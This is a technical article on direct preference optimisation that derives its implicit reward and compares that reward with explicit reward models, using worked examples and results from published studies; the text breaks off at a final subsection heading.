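# The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation, and choosing among sampled responses with explicit scorers

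## How DPO turns a language model into a scorer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to pursue the same aim as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers were then using to fit chatbots to people's preferences. RLHF trains one model to score responses and another to write responses that get high scores. DPO drops the scoring model and trains the writing model directly on the judgements.

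DPO trains no separate scoring model, but the language model it trains can still be used to score responses. A response's *implicit reward* is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a copy from before training, multiplied by a constant. It measures how much training has changed the response's probability. In theory, it matches the reward that a separate scoring model would have had to learn, apart from an offset that is the same for every response to a given prompt. In practice, it is an estimate, and a model that writes good responses may not be good at scoring them.

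DPO now tends to be one of several training stages. The pipelines behind the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, examined in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), run supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some recent recipes omit DPO. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the reward applies to responses the model itself has just generated.

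### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k}).$$

Such products are tiny for anything longer than a few words, so people work with their logarithms, which add up token by token. A log-probability of −40 corresponds to about four chances in a billion billion. The model being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions. Its symbol is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters.

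DPO trains on *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt, a better response (the chosen one, $y^+$) and a worse response (the rejected one, $y^-$). Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One response describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful landing in 1969; the other says that people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. A judge with a six-year-old in mind would choose the second.

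According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, most current DPO work gets its preference labels from a strong language model rather than a person. Some of the data for OLMo 3 used a cruder rule that treated a large model's responses as chosen and a much smaller model's as rejected.

Judges disagree with each other and with themselves, so a theory of the labels has to leave room for chance. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them two at a time. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two scores like this:

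$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction. DPO depends on this property, as the derivation below shows.

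The model also makes the strong assumption that a single number per response can capture preferences. Such scores cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and when judges have opposite tastes, the model averages their preferences.

### Explicit reward models

Nobody observes $r^*$, so RLHF estimates it with an *explicit reward model*. Developers usually build one from an existing language model. As the network reads a prompt and a response it produces a long list of numbers, the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, from which an ordinary language model would go on to predict the next token. The reward model replaces that last step with a linear layer, a list of weights $u$ of the same length, and returns one number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it as

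$$r_{\phi}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle .$$

Here $\phi$ covers both the weights $u$ and the parameters of the network underneath, since training adjusts both. It does so by making the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal L(r)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb E$ denotes an average over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores much lower.

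A developer can use a score to train the policy to write higher-scoring responses. The other use is best-of-$n$ sampling, which means drawing $n$ responses to a prompt and returning the one a scorer rates highest.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

RLHF trains the policy to increase its score from a reward model. The reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data. Without a constraint, the policy will drift to text where the score means little, or settle on a few high-scoring answers and repeat them. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the policy for moving away from it.

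The charge is in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

In words: draw responses from the policy, note for each how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, on a log scale, and take the average. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The full objective is

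$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further when that increases the reward.

The standard way to optimise this objective is with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, the algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's parameters, and the process repeats. This works, but developers have to run several large models at once and generate text throughout training, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the procedure as complex and often unstable. They started from the fact that the objective has an exact solution, which one can write down without reinforcement learning.

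### The optimal policy

Fix a prompt and, to keep the formulas short, leave it out of the notation for now, so that $\pi(y)$ stands for the probability of response $y$ to that prompt and $r(y)$ for its reward. With the penalty inside the average, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Rewriting $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ then lets the reward slip inside the logarithm:

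$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This almost has the form of a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, which is the reference model's probabilities with each one scaled up or down according to reward. The obstacle is that the scaled numbers no longer add up to one, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing by their sum repairs that. The sum is the normalising term, or partition function, which keeps its $x$ here because it varies from prompt to prompt:

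$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Calling the normalised distribution $\pi^*$, and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ to make up for the division, one gets

$$\min_{\pi}\;D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x).$$

The second term depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, and the choice of policy has no effect on it. The first term is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

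$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and their rewards are 0 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1 and about 7.39. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.8 and 1.48, whose sum $Z$ is 2.28, so the optimal policy gives A 35% and B 65%. With $\beta=1$, the same rewards would raise B only from 20% to 23%.

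The formula is of little direct use for real text, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens.

### Reading the reward off the policy

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. It gives the best policy for a known reward; taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

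$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is easy to compute, since it needs only the response's probability under two models. The second still contains the impossible sum. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a preference pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. On subtraction $\beta\log Z(x)$ drops out:

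$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

What remains of the reward after the normalising term has gone is the implicit reward. For any policy $\pi_\theta$, and with the prompt back in the notation, it is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\Big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big).$$

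In the toy case, the implicit reward for A is $0.1\times\log(0.35/0.80)$, or about −0.08, and for B it is $0.1\times\log(0.65/0.20)$, or about 0.12. Both are lower than the original rewards by $\beta\log Z=0.08$, but the gap between them is still 0.2. The missing offset doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but it does affect comparisons across prompts.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to exactly one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided the reference model gives every response some probability above zero. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, because such functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. The function of this form is unique because probabilities must sum to one. This constraint also gives the implicit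 reward a natural zero point, at a response exactly as probable as before training. If one response gains probability, others must lose it, so the scores cannot all rise together, as those of an explicit reward model can.

### The loss

The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum and fit it to the labels, with the same loss that trains an explicit reward model:

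$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta;\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

Razin and colleagues stress how similar this makes the two kinds of scorer. Both can start from the same language model and be trained on the same pairs with the same loss, so that they differ only in how they compute a response's score. The explicit model applies a linear layer to a hidden representation, whereas the implicit reward adds up changes in log-probability over the response's tokens.

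The gradient of the loss, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the parameters, shows what happens at each step:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand bracket raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor in front of it scales this update. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favours the rejected response and close to 0 when it strongly favours the chosen one, so training concentrates on the pairs it currently gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

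### Exact at the optimum, approximate in training

We can compute the implicit reward exactly for any policy and reference model, but treating it as the reward behind the labels is an approximation. That identity holds for the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and a trained policy differs from $\pi^*$ for several reasons.

The derivation assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. But a neural network has a limited number of parameters, shared across all its responses, so raising the probability of one response also affects others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when no setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward, DPO fits the nearest reward that the network can express, where "nearest" depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. The result can reverse some preferences or lower the average reward of the policy's responses.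 This can happen even with unlimited pairs whose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so more or cleaner data would not fix it.

Real data are limited too. The loss depends only on responses that appear in some pair, and standard DPO never samples from the policy during training to check what has happened to the others. Most pairs also have only one label. Because $-\log\sigma$ keeps falling as its argument grows, no finite margin minimises the loss on such a pair, so the size of the scores depends partly on when the developer stopped training.

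The implicit reward also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, as explicit reward models do. How much harm these problems do is an empirical question, but researchers who rely on the implicit reward take precautions. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, for example, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it to rank a model's new responses but mix the original preference data back into training, because they regard the score as an imperfect proxy for human preferences.

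### A worked pair

Take one preference pair and $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The log-probabilities are natural logarithms.

| Response | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −45 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected | −38 | −36 | −2 | −0.2 |

Training has multiplied the probability of the chosen response by $e^5$, or about 148, and cut that of the rejected response to roughly a seventh. The reward margin, the difference between the two scores, is $0.5-(-0.2)=0.7$, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.7)\approx0.67$. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, although the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response.

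Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero, the predicted preference was 50%, and the loss on this pair was $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss is now about 0.40. The pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.33, so further training would still widen the margin, but less strongly.

The choice of $\beta$ affects how confident the prediction looks. With the same log-probabilities and $\beta=0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising Reddit posts, the margin would be 3.5 and the predicted preference 97%. The two responses would stay in the same order, because $\beta$ multiplies both scores by the same positive number. $\beta$ is therefore irrelevant when picking the better of two responses from a finished model, though it does influence which policy training produces.

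According to the *TRL documentation*, the DPO trainer in Hugging Face's widely used open-source library logs the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, that of the rejected ones, the average margin, and the *reward accuracy*, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. The pair above counts as a full success by this last measure, and would still do so if its margin were 0.001.

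## Ranking by probability and ranking by implicit reward

In the worked pair above, the chosen response ranks first by implicit reward but second by probability, since the policy is still about seven times as likely to generate the rejected response. People often confuse these two rankings because both come from the same trained model and both seem to describe what the model has learned to prefer.

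They differ because the reference model started so far from the labels. It gave the rejected response a lead of 9 units of log-probability, and training cut the lead to 2. The implicit reward measures the 7 units gained, whereas the probability ranking depends on the 2 that remain. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the chosen response's lead under the policy, and $c$ for the rejected response's lead under the reference model:

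$$\Delta_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)},\qquad c=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}.$$

The reward margin is then $\beta(\Delta_\theta+c)$. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly when $\Delta_\theta>-c$, and the policy's probabilities do so when $\Delta_\theta>0$. With $c=9$, any policy with $\Delta_\theta$ between −9 and 0 ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward but incorrectly by probability. If the reference model already favours the chosen response and training shrinks that lead without removing it, the probabilities rank the pair correctly and the implicit reward does not.

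Such disagreements are common. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO without a reference model, drew attention to the mismatch between DPO's reward and the average log-probability per token. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported that after DPO, the implicit reward's ordering and the probability ordering agree only about 50% of the time, roughly as often as two unrelated rankings would.

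### How often the chosen response is more probable

The *likelihood ranking accuracy* of a policy is the share of preference pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured it for a range of open models and found that most preference-trained ones scored below 60% on common datasets. The table gives their results for two DPO models on the validation pairs of Alpaca Farm, a dataset with several human votes on each pair. The idealised figures are estimates of the accuracy that perfect training would achieve, given as the minimum, median and maximum over five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10.

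| Model | Measure | Actual | Idealised (min / median / max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | Whole-response probability | 42% | 90% / 99% / 100% |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | Length-normalised | 54% | 86% / 98% / 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | Whole-response probability | 42% | 91% / 99% / 100% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | Length-normalised | 53% | 87% / 97% / 100% |

A score of 42% is below chance, and length probably explains much of it. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, and chosen responses tend to be longer. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected one has 100 tokens averaging −1. The chosen response is more probable per token, but its total log-probability is −160, against −100 for the rejected one. Length normalisation compares the averages instead, which brings both models slightly above chance. Chen and colleagues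 report both versions but doubt that the normalised one means much in practice, because there is no clear way to sample text from length-normalised probabilities.

Comparisons with other models suggest that the measure has little to do with DPO. The much older and weaker GPT-2 scored 40% on the same pairs without normalisation. Zephyr rose from 41.5% to 42.1% after DPO, and Tulu 2 from 41.9% to 42.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses did not help much either, which is unsurprising because it does not show the model which responses are worse.

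### What perfect training would achieve

The idealised figures come from the optimal policy that the previous section derived. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers the chosen response, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

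So perfect training does not guarantee a correct probability ranking. In the worked pair, with $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response becomes more probable than the rejected one only if more than 71% of judges prefer it. If the true share is 67%, the policy is already optimal for that pair and should keep giving the rejected response the higher probability, because the KL penalty balances the judges' preferences against closeness to the reference model.

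How often the compromise goes against the judges depends on how strong their preferences are, and published estimates of that strength differ widely. Chen and colleagues had four votes per pair. When all four votes favoured the same response, Chen and colleagues set the odds of a judge preferring it at about 1,000 to 1. At $\beta=0.1$, those odds are enough to overturn a lead of 69 units of log-probability under the reference model. Four people agreeing is weak evidence that 999 in 1,000 would, so the median of 99% looks too high.

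Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, used the same relation and reached a much more pessimistic result. They calculated that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$, even the optimal policy would fail to favour the chosen response in 45.5% of pairs. But their average reward gap was only 0.02 (0.20 after dividing by $\beta$), at which judges would pick the chosen response about 50.5% of the time. With preferences this weak, the calculation mostly counts the pairs in which the reference model favours the rejected response. The true figure is presumably between the two estimates, and finding it would require many votes per pair.

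### How low the loss has to go

Chen and colleagues also tracked how the ranking of 1,000 training pairs changed during training. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with three random seeds each. In the Pythia run they show in detail, the loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew. Yet at the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The ranking improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

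Their Theorem 4.1 gives the loss a pair must reach before its ranking is right. For a pair with reference log-ratio $c$, the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one if and only if

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(x,y^+,y^-)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

The proof uses the loss on a pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta+c))$, which falls as $\Delta_\theta$ rises. At $\Delta_\theta=0$, where the two responses are equally probable, the loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Any lower loss therefore means that the chosen response is more probable.

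For the worked pair, $\beta c=0.9$ and the required loss is about 0.341. The actual loss is about 0.403, so the ranking is still wrong. With $\beta=0.1$ throughout, the requirement tightens quickly as the reference model's error grows:

| Rejected response's lead under the reference model, $c$ | Loss required for a correct ranking | Preference the implicit reward must then predict |
|---|---|---|
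| 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.341 | 71% |
| 30 | 0.049 | 95% |
| 47 | 0.009 | 99% |

The last row is not an extreme case, since Yang and colleagues found that the reference log-ratio had a standard deviation of about 47 across their training pairs. To correct an error of that size, DPO would have to predict that 99% of judges agree with the label, which would be wrong for many pairs.

With a smaller $\beta$, the loss doesn't have to fall as far. At $\beta=0.01$, the worked pair would need a loss of only 0.649. But the policy would still have to shift the two log-probabilities by the same 9 units relative to each other, so the threshold measures difficulty only for a given $\beta$. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs with the largest reference errors were substantially longer than the easy pairs and generally had more ambiguous labels.

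The problem is worse for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. If the reference model's error exceeds that margin, even a policy with zero loss ranks the pair wrongly by probability.

### Which ranking matters

These results don't show that the implicit reward is a poor scorer. A response's probability depends heavily on its length, how common its wording is, and what the model learned before preference training. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of their influence. In the Pythia run, the average reward margin kept growing among pairs whose probability ranking stayed wrong, so a model can score 42% on probability ranking and far higher on implicit reward ranking. The next section covers how well the implicit reward ranks pairs outside the training data.

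Chen and colleagues nonetheless consider the probability ranking more important in practice, because a deployed model samples its responses from the policy, not from the ratio between policy and reference. This is a fair point about generating responses, since users will see bad responses if training leaves them more probable than good ones. For scoring responses that already exist, though, the ratio is the relevant quantity to test.

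Even for writing, the probability ranking is an indirect guide. Many datasets contain responses written by other models or by people, and the policy might never produce either response in a pair. In that case, it makes no practical difference to the policy's output whether one of them has a log-probability of −160 or −100. The *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to another model's, is closer to what users care about.

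To see how ranking accuracy and win rate are related, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses from successive versions of Pythia-2.8B with those of the reference model, on 500 training prompts. Early in DPO training, both measures rose. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. The loss on test data was still decreasing, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

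In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference term $c$ in the loss by a constant between 0 and 2. When the constant was 1.25 or more, the model stayed closer to the reference and the two measures moved together. They suspect that pushing margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training, which is plausible but untested. They measured win rates only on Pythia.

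*Preference learning made easy* goes further and argues that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both how often each response occurs and which responses people prefer. DPO does not optimise win rate directly. Methods that do so have theoretical advantages over DPO, but the paper finds that they underperform in practice because they are hard to optimise.

### Attempts to correct the probability ranking

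Several later methods try to keep DPO working on a pair until the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Yuan and colleagues attribute the pairs left in the wrong order to what they call premature satisfaction, in which the gradient weight on a pair shrinks once the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. In their example, with $\beta=1$, the chosen response trails the rejected one by 3 units under the reference model and by 1 unit under the policy, and the pair's weight has fallen to 0.12. At $\beta=0.1$, a more usual value, the same pair would have a weight of 0.45, so the effect is serious only when the reference model's error is large.

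Their method, HyPO, sets $c$ to zero whenever it is positive, which raises the weight on the pair in the worked example from 0.33 to 0.55. In a matched comparison on a Llama-3-8B model, ranking held-out pairs by likelihood was 60.4% accurate with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO, and a judge preferred HyPO's responses 56% of the time. HyPO's headline benchmark gains are larger, but those runs also used a better reference model and an extra margin. Without these additions, its lead over DPO was a little over half as large.

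Yang and colleagues call the region where $\Delta_\theta$ lies between $-c$ and 0 the "undesirable solution space", which includes the worked pair. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever the optimal policy would favour the rejected response. This seems overstated, because Chen and colleagues prove that both methods have the same optimum when given the true share of judges who prefer each response. DPO departs from that optimum when each pair has a single label treated as certain, whichever response the reference model favours.

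Their experiments are more persuasive. They worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were 17%, 15% and 16%. Their method, which requires an extra margin from each pair, reached 28%, 27% and 24%. With the normal reference model, they also tried setting positive values of $c$ to zero, which is the core of HyPO. This variant scored 24%, compared with 34% for their method, though that comparison does not include DPO.

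*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalises the response that the reference model produces by always choosing the most probable next token. The penalty applies only while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

*FocalPO* (2025) obtained better results than DPO by putting less weight on wrongly ranked pairs, and worse results by putting more weight on them. This appears to conflict with HyPO, but *FocalPO* sorts pairs by implicit reward and HyPO sorts them by probability. The worked pair is correctly ranked by implicit reward and wrongly ranked by probability, so both methods would give it more emphasis than DPO does.

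### Alignment as reranking

*HEAL* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the probability question from pairs to longer lists. It treats the possible responses to a prompt as a list ordered by probability, and preference training as an attempt to reorder that list to match a trusted scorer's. Its ranking accuracy is Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings, rescaled so that, without ties, it equals the share of response pairs that both orderings rank the same way. The paper also introduces UniHypoBench, a test set of 2,985 prompts with more than eight responses each.

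For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the reward model ArmoRM as the trusted scorer in both training and testing, they found the following accuracies without length normalisation:

| Test set | Before preference training | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (same source as the training data) | 53.1% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 47.4% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| UniHypoBench | 54.2% | 54.2% | 63.6% |

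DPO can therefore improve the probability ranking noticeably on prompts like those in training, more than the Zephyr and Tulu figures suggest. But when a different reward model supplied the trusted ordering, accuracy on UltraFeedback rose only from 49.9% to 50.5% after DPO. The accuracy of a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters barely changed, even on UltraFeedback with ArmoRM. All the models came from the Llama family, so other families may behave differently.

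Huo and colleagues also ranked responses that the 8-billion-parameter models had sampled themselves, which avoids the objection that a policy might never write the responses in a dataset. Accuracy was 55.9% for the original model, 56.0% after DPO and 61.5% after SimPO, so a DPO model's raw probabilities are a weak basis for choosing among its own samples.

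## How accurately the implicit reward ranks pairs

Researchers assess how well the implicit reward ranks pairs by comparing its reward accuracy with that of an explicit reward model, ideally one trained from the same language model on the same preference pairs. Both score pairs that were not used to train either, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

No scorer should be expected to reach 100% accuracy, because the judges who label the pairs disagree. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that this disagreement limits accuracy to roughly 60% to 70% on two older datasets often used for testing. Random guessing would score 50%, so a gap of three percentage points between two scorers is a substantial part of the 10 to 20 points available.

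### The first comparisons

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of scorer in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. They started from Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used four random seeds. Every scorer was trained for one pass through the same 92,858 preference pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size. They set DPO's additional parameter, $\beta$, to 0.05.

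On the validation pairs, the explicit reward models had average accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%, from the smallest model to the largest. The DPO models were less accurate at all three sizes, and this held across the seeds. Huang and colleagues show the DPO accuracies only as points on a chart, so the size of the gap can only be estimated.

The validation pairs in this dataset are unusually varied. Each pair compares summaries from two different sources, such as a particular trained model. The training data contain 47 pairings of sources and the validation data contain 241, so the test measured how well each scorer generalised to unfamiliar summaries as well as to new posts.

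Huang and colleagues suspected three causes. The explicit model's loss depends only on its output at the final token of a response, whereas DPO's loss involves every token. DPO's loss also contains $\beta$, which the explicit model's loss does not. Finally, the explicit model's linear layer can easily change the score by a large amount, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. They did not test these explanations separately. Identical settings, such as the learning rate, may also suit one loss better than the other.

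Lambert and colleagues instead compared more than 80 finished models on their benchmark, RewardBench. Four of its sections cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. Many of the response pairs in these sections have a checkable reason why one response is better, such as a bug in the other. A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages accuracy over the test sets of four older preference datasets. The table shows two DPO models and two explicit reward models.

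| Scorer | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 70B (DPO) | 97.5% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 52.8% |
| Zephyr 7B Beta (DPO) | 95.3% | 62.7% | 61.0% | 77.9% | 52.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B (explicit) | 96.9% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
| Eurus-RM-7B (explicit) | 98.0% | 65.6% | 81.2% | 86.3% | 71.7% |

The DPO models do about as well as the other models on chat and trick questions but little better than chance on the older datasets. Lambert and colleagues concluded that DPO models fail to generalise to popular preference test sets, and they thought the other sections made DPO look better than it is.

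This is weaker evidence than the summarisation study, because the models differ in size, starting point and training data. Some explicit reward models on the leaderboard had trained on the training portions of the older datasets. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the Starling models had not trained on them and still scored about 71%.

Some of the DPO scores may have been computed with the wrong reference model. Computing an implicit reward requires the exact reference model from training, and developers do not always say which one they used. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but incorrect reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. The chat version of Qwen 1.5 with 7 billion parameters scored only 53.6% on the Chat section, and its score rose by 35.8 points when they left out the reference model. They list the Qwen models among those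 with unclear documentation, so the reference was probably wrong. The Qwen models also had the lowest Prior Sets scores, between 41% and 43%, which are best ignored. The Tülu and Zephyr models, whose training is better documented, scored between 48% and 54% on that section.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The most thorough matched comparison is *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024). They started with three models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. From each, they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena conversations, or Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF). They repeated everything with three random seeds.

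They then tested each scorer on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The second test involves a *distribution shift*, meaning that the test data differ systematically from the training data. The prompts cover different subjects, other models wrote the responses, and sometimes a different kind of judge supplied the labels. Averaging their results over the three training datasets gives these accuracies:

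| Base model | Familiar data, DPO | Familiar data, explicit | Shifted data, DPO | Shifted data, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The implicit reward and the explicit reward model are almost level on familiar data, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs, but the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of runs on shifted data. Its advantage there was modest. Across all their tests of shifted data, Lin and colleagues found that the DPO models were less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

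Moving to unfamiliar data lowers accuracy more than the choice of scorer does. The explicit models lost about 10 points on average and the DPO models about 13. A developer who can collect preference pairs resembling the intended use may therefore gain more from doing so than from switching to an explicit reward model.

Some results also differ from the averages. After training on Arena conversations, the Gemma-2B DPO model beat its explicit counterpart by about one point on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another general chat dataset. After training on HH-RLHF, it trailed by about five points on both Nectar and Arena. The DPO model seems to do relatively well when new data resemble its training data, which fits the near tie on familiar data.

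#### Changing one thing at a time

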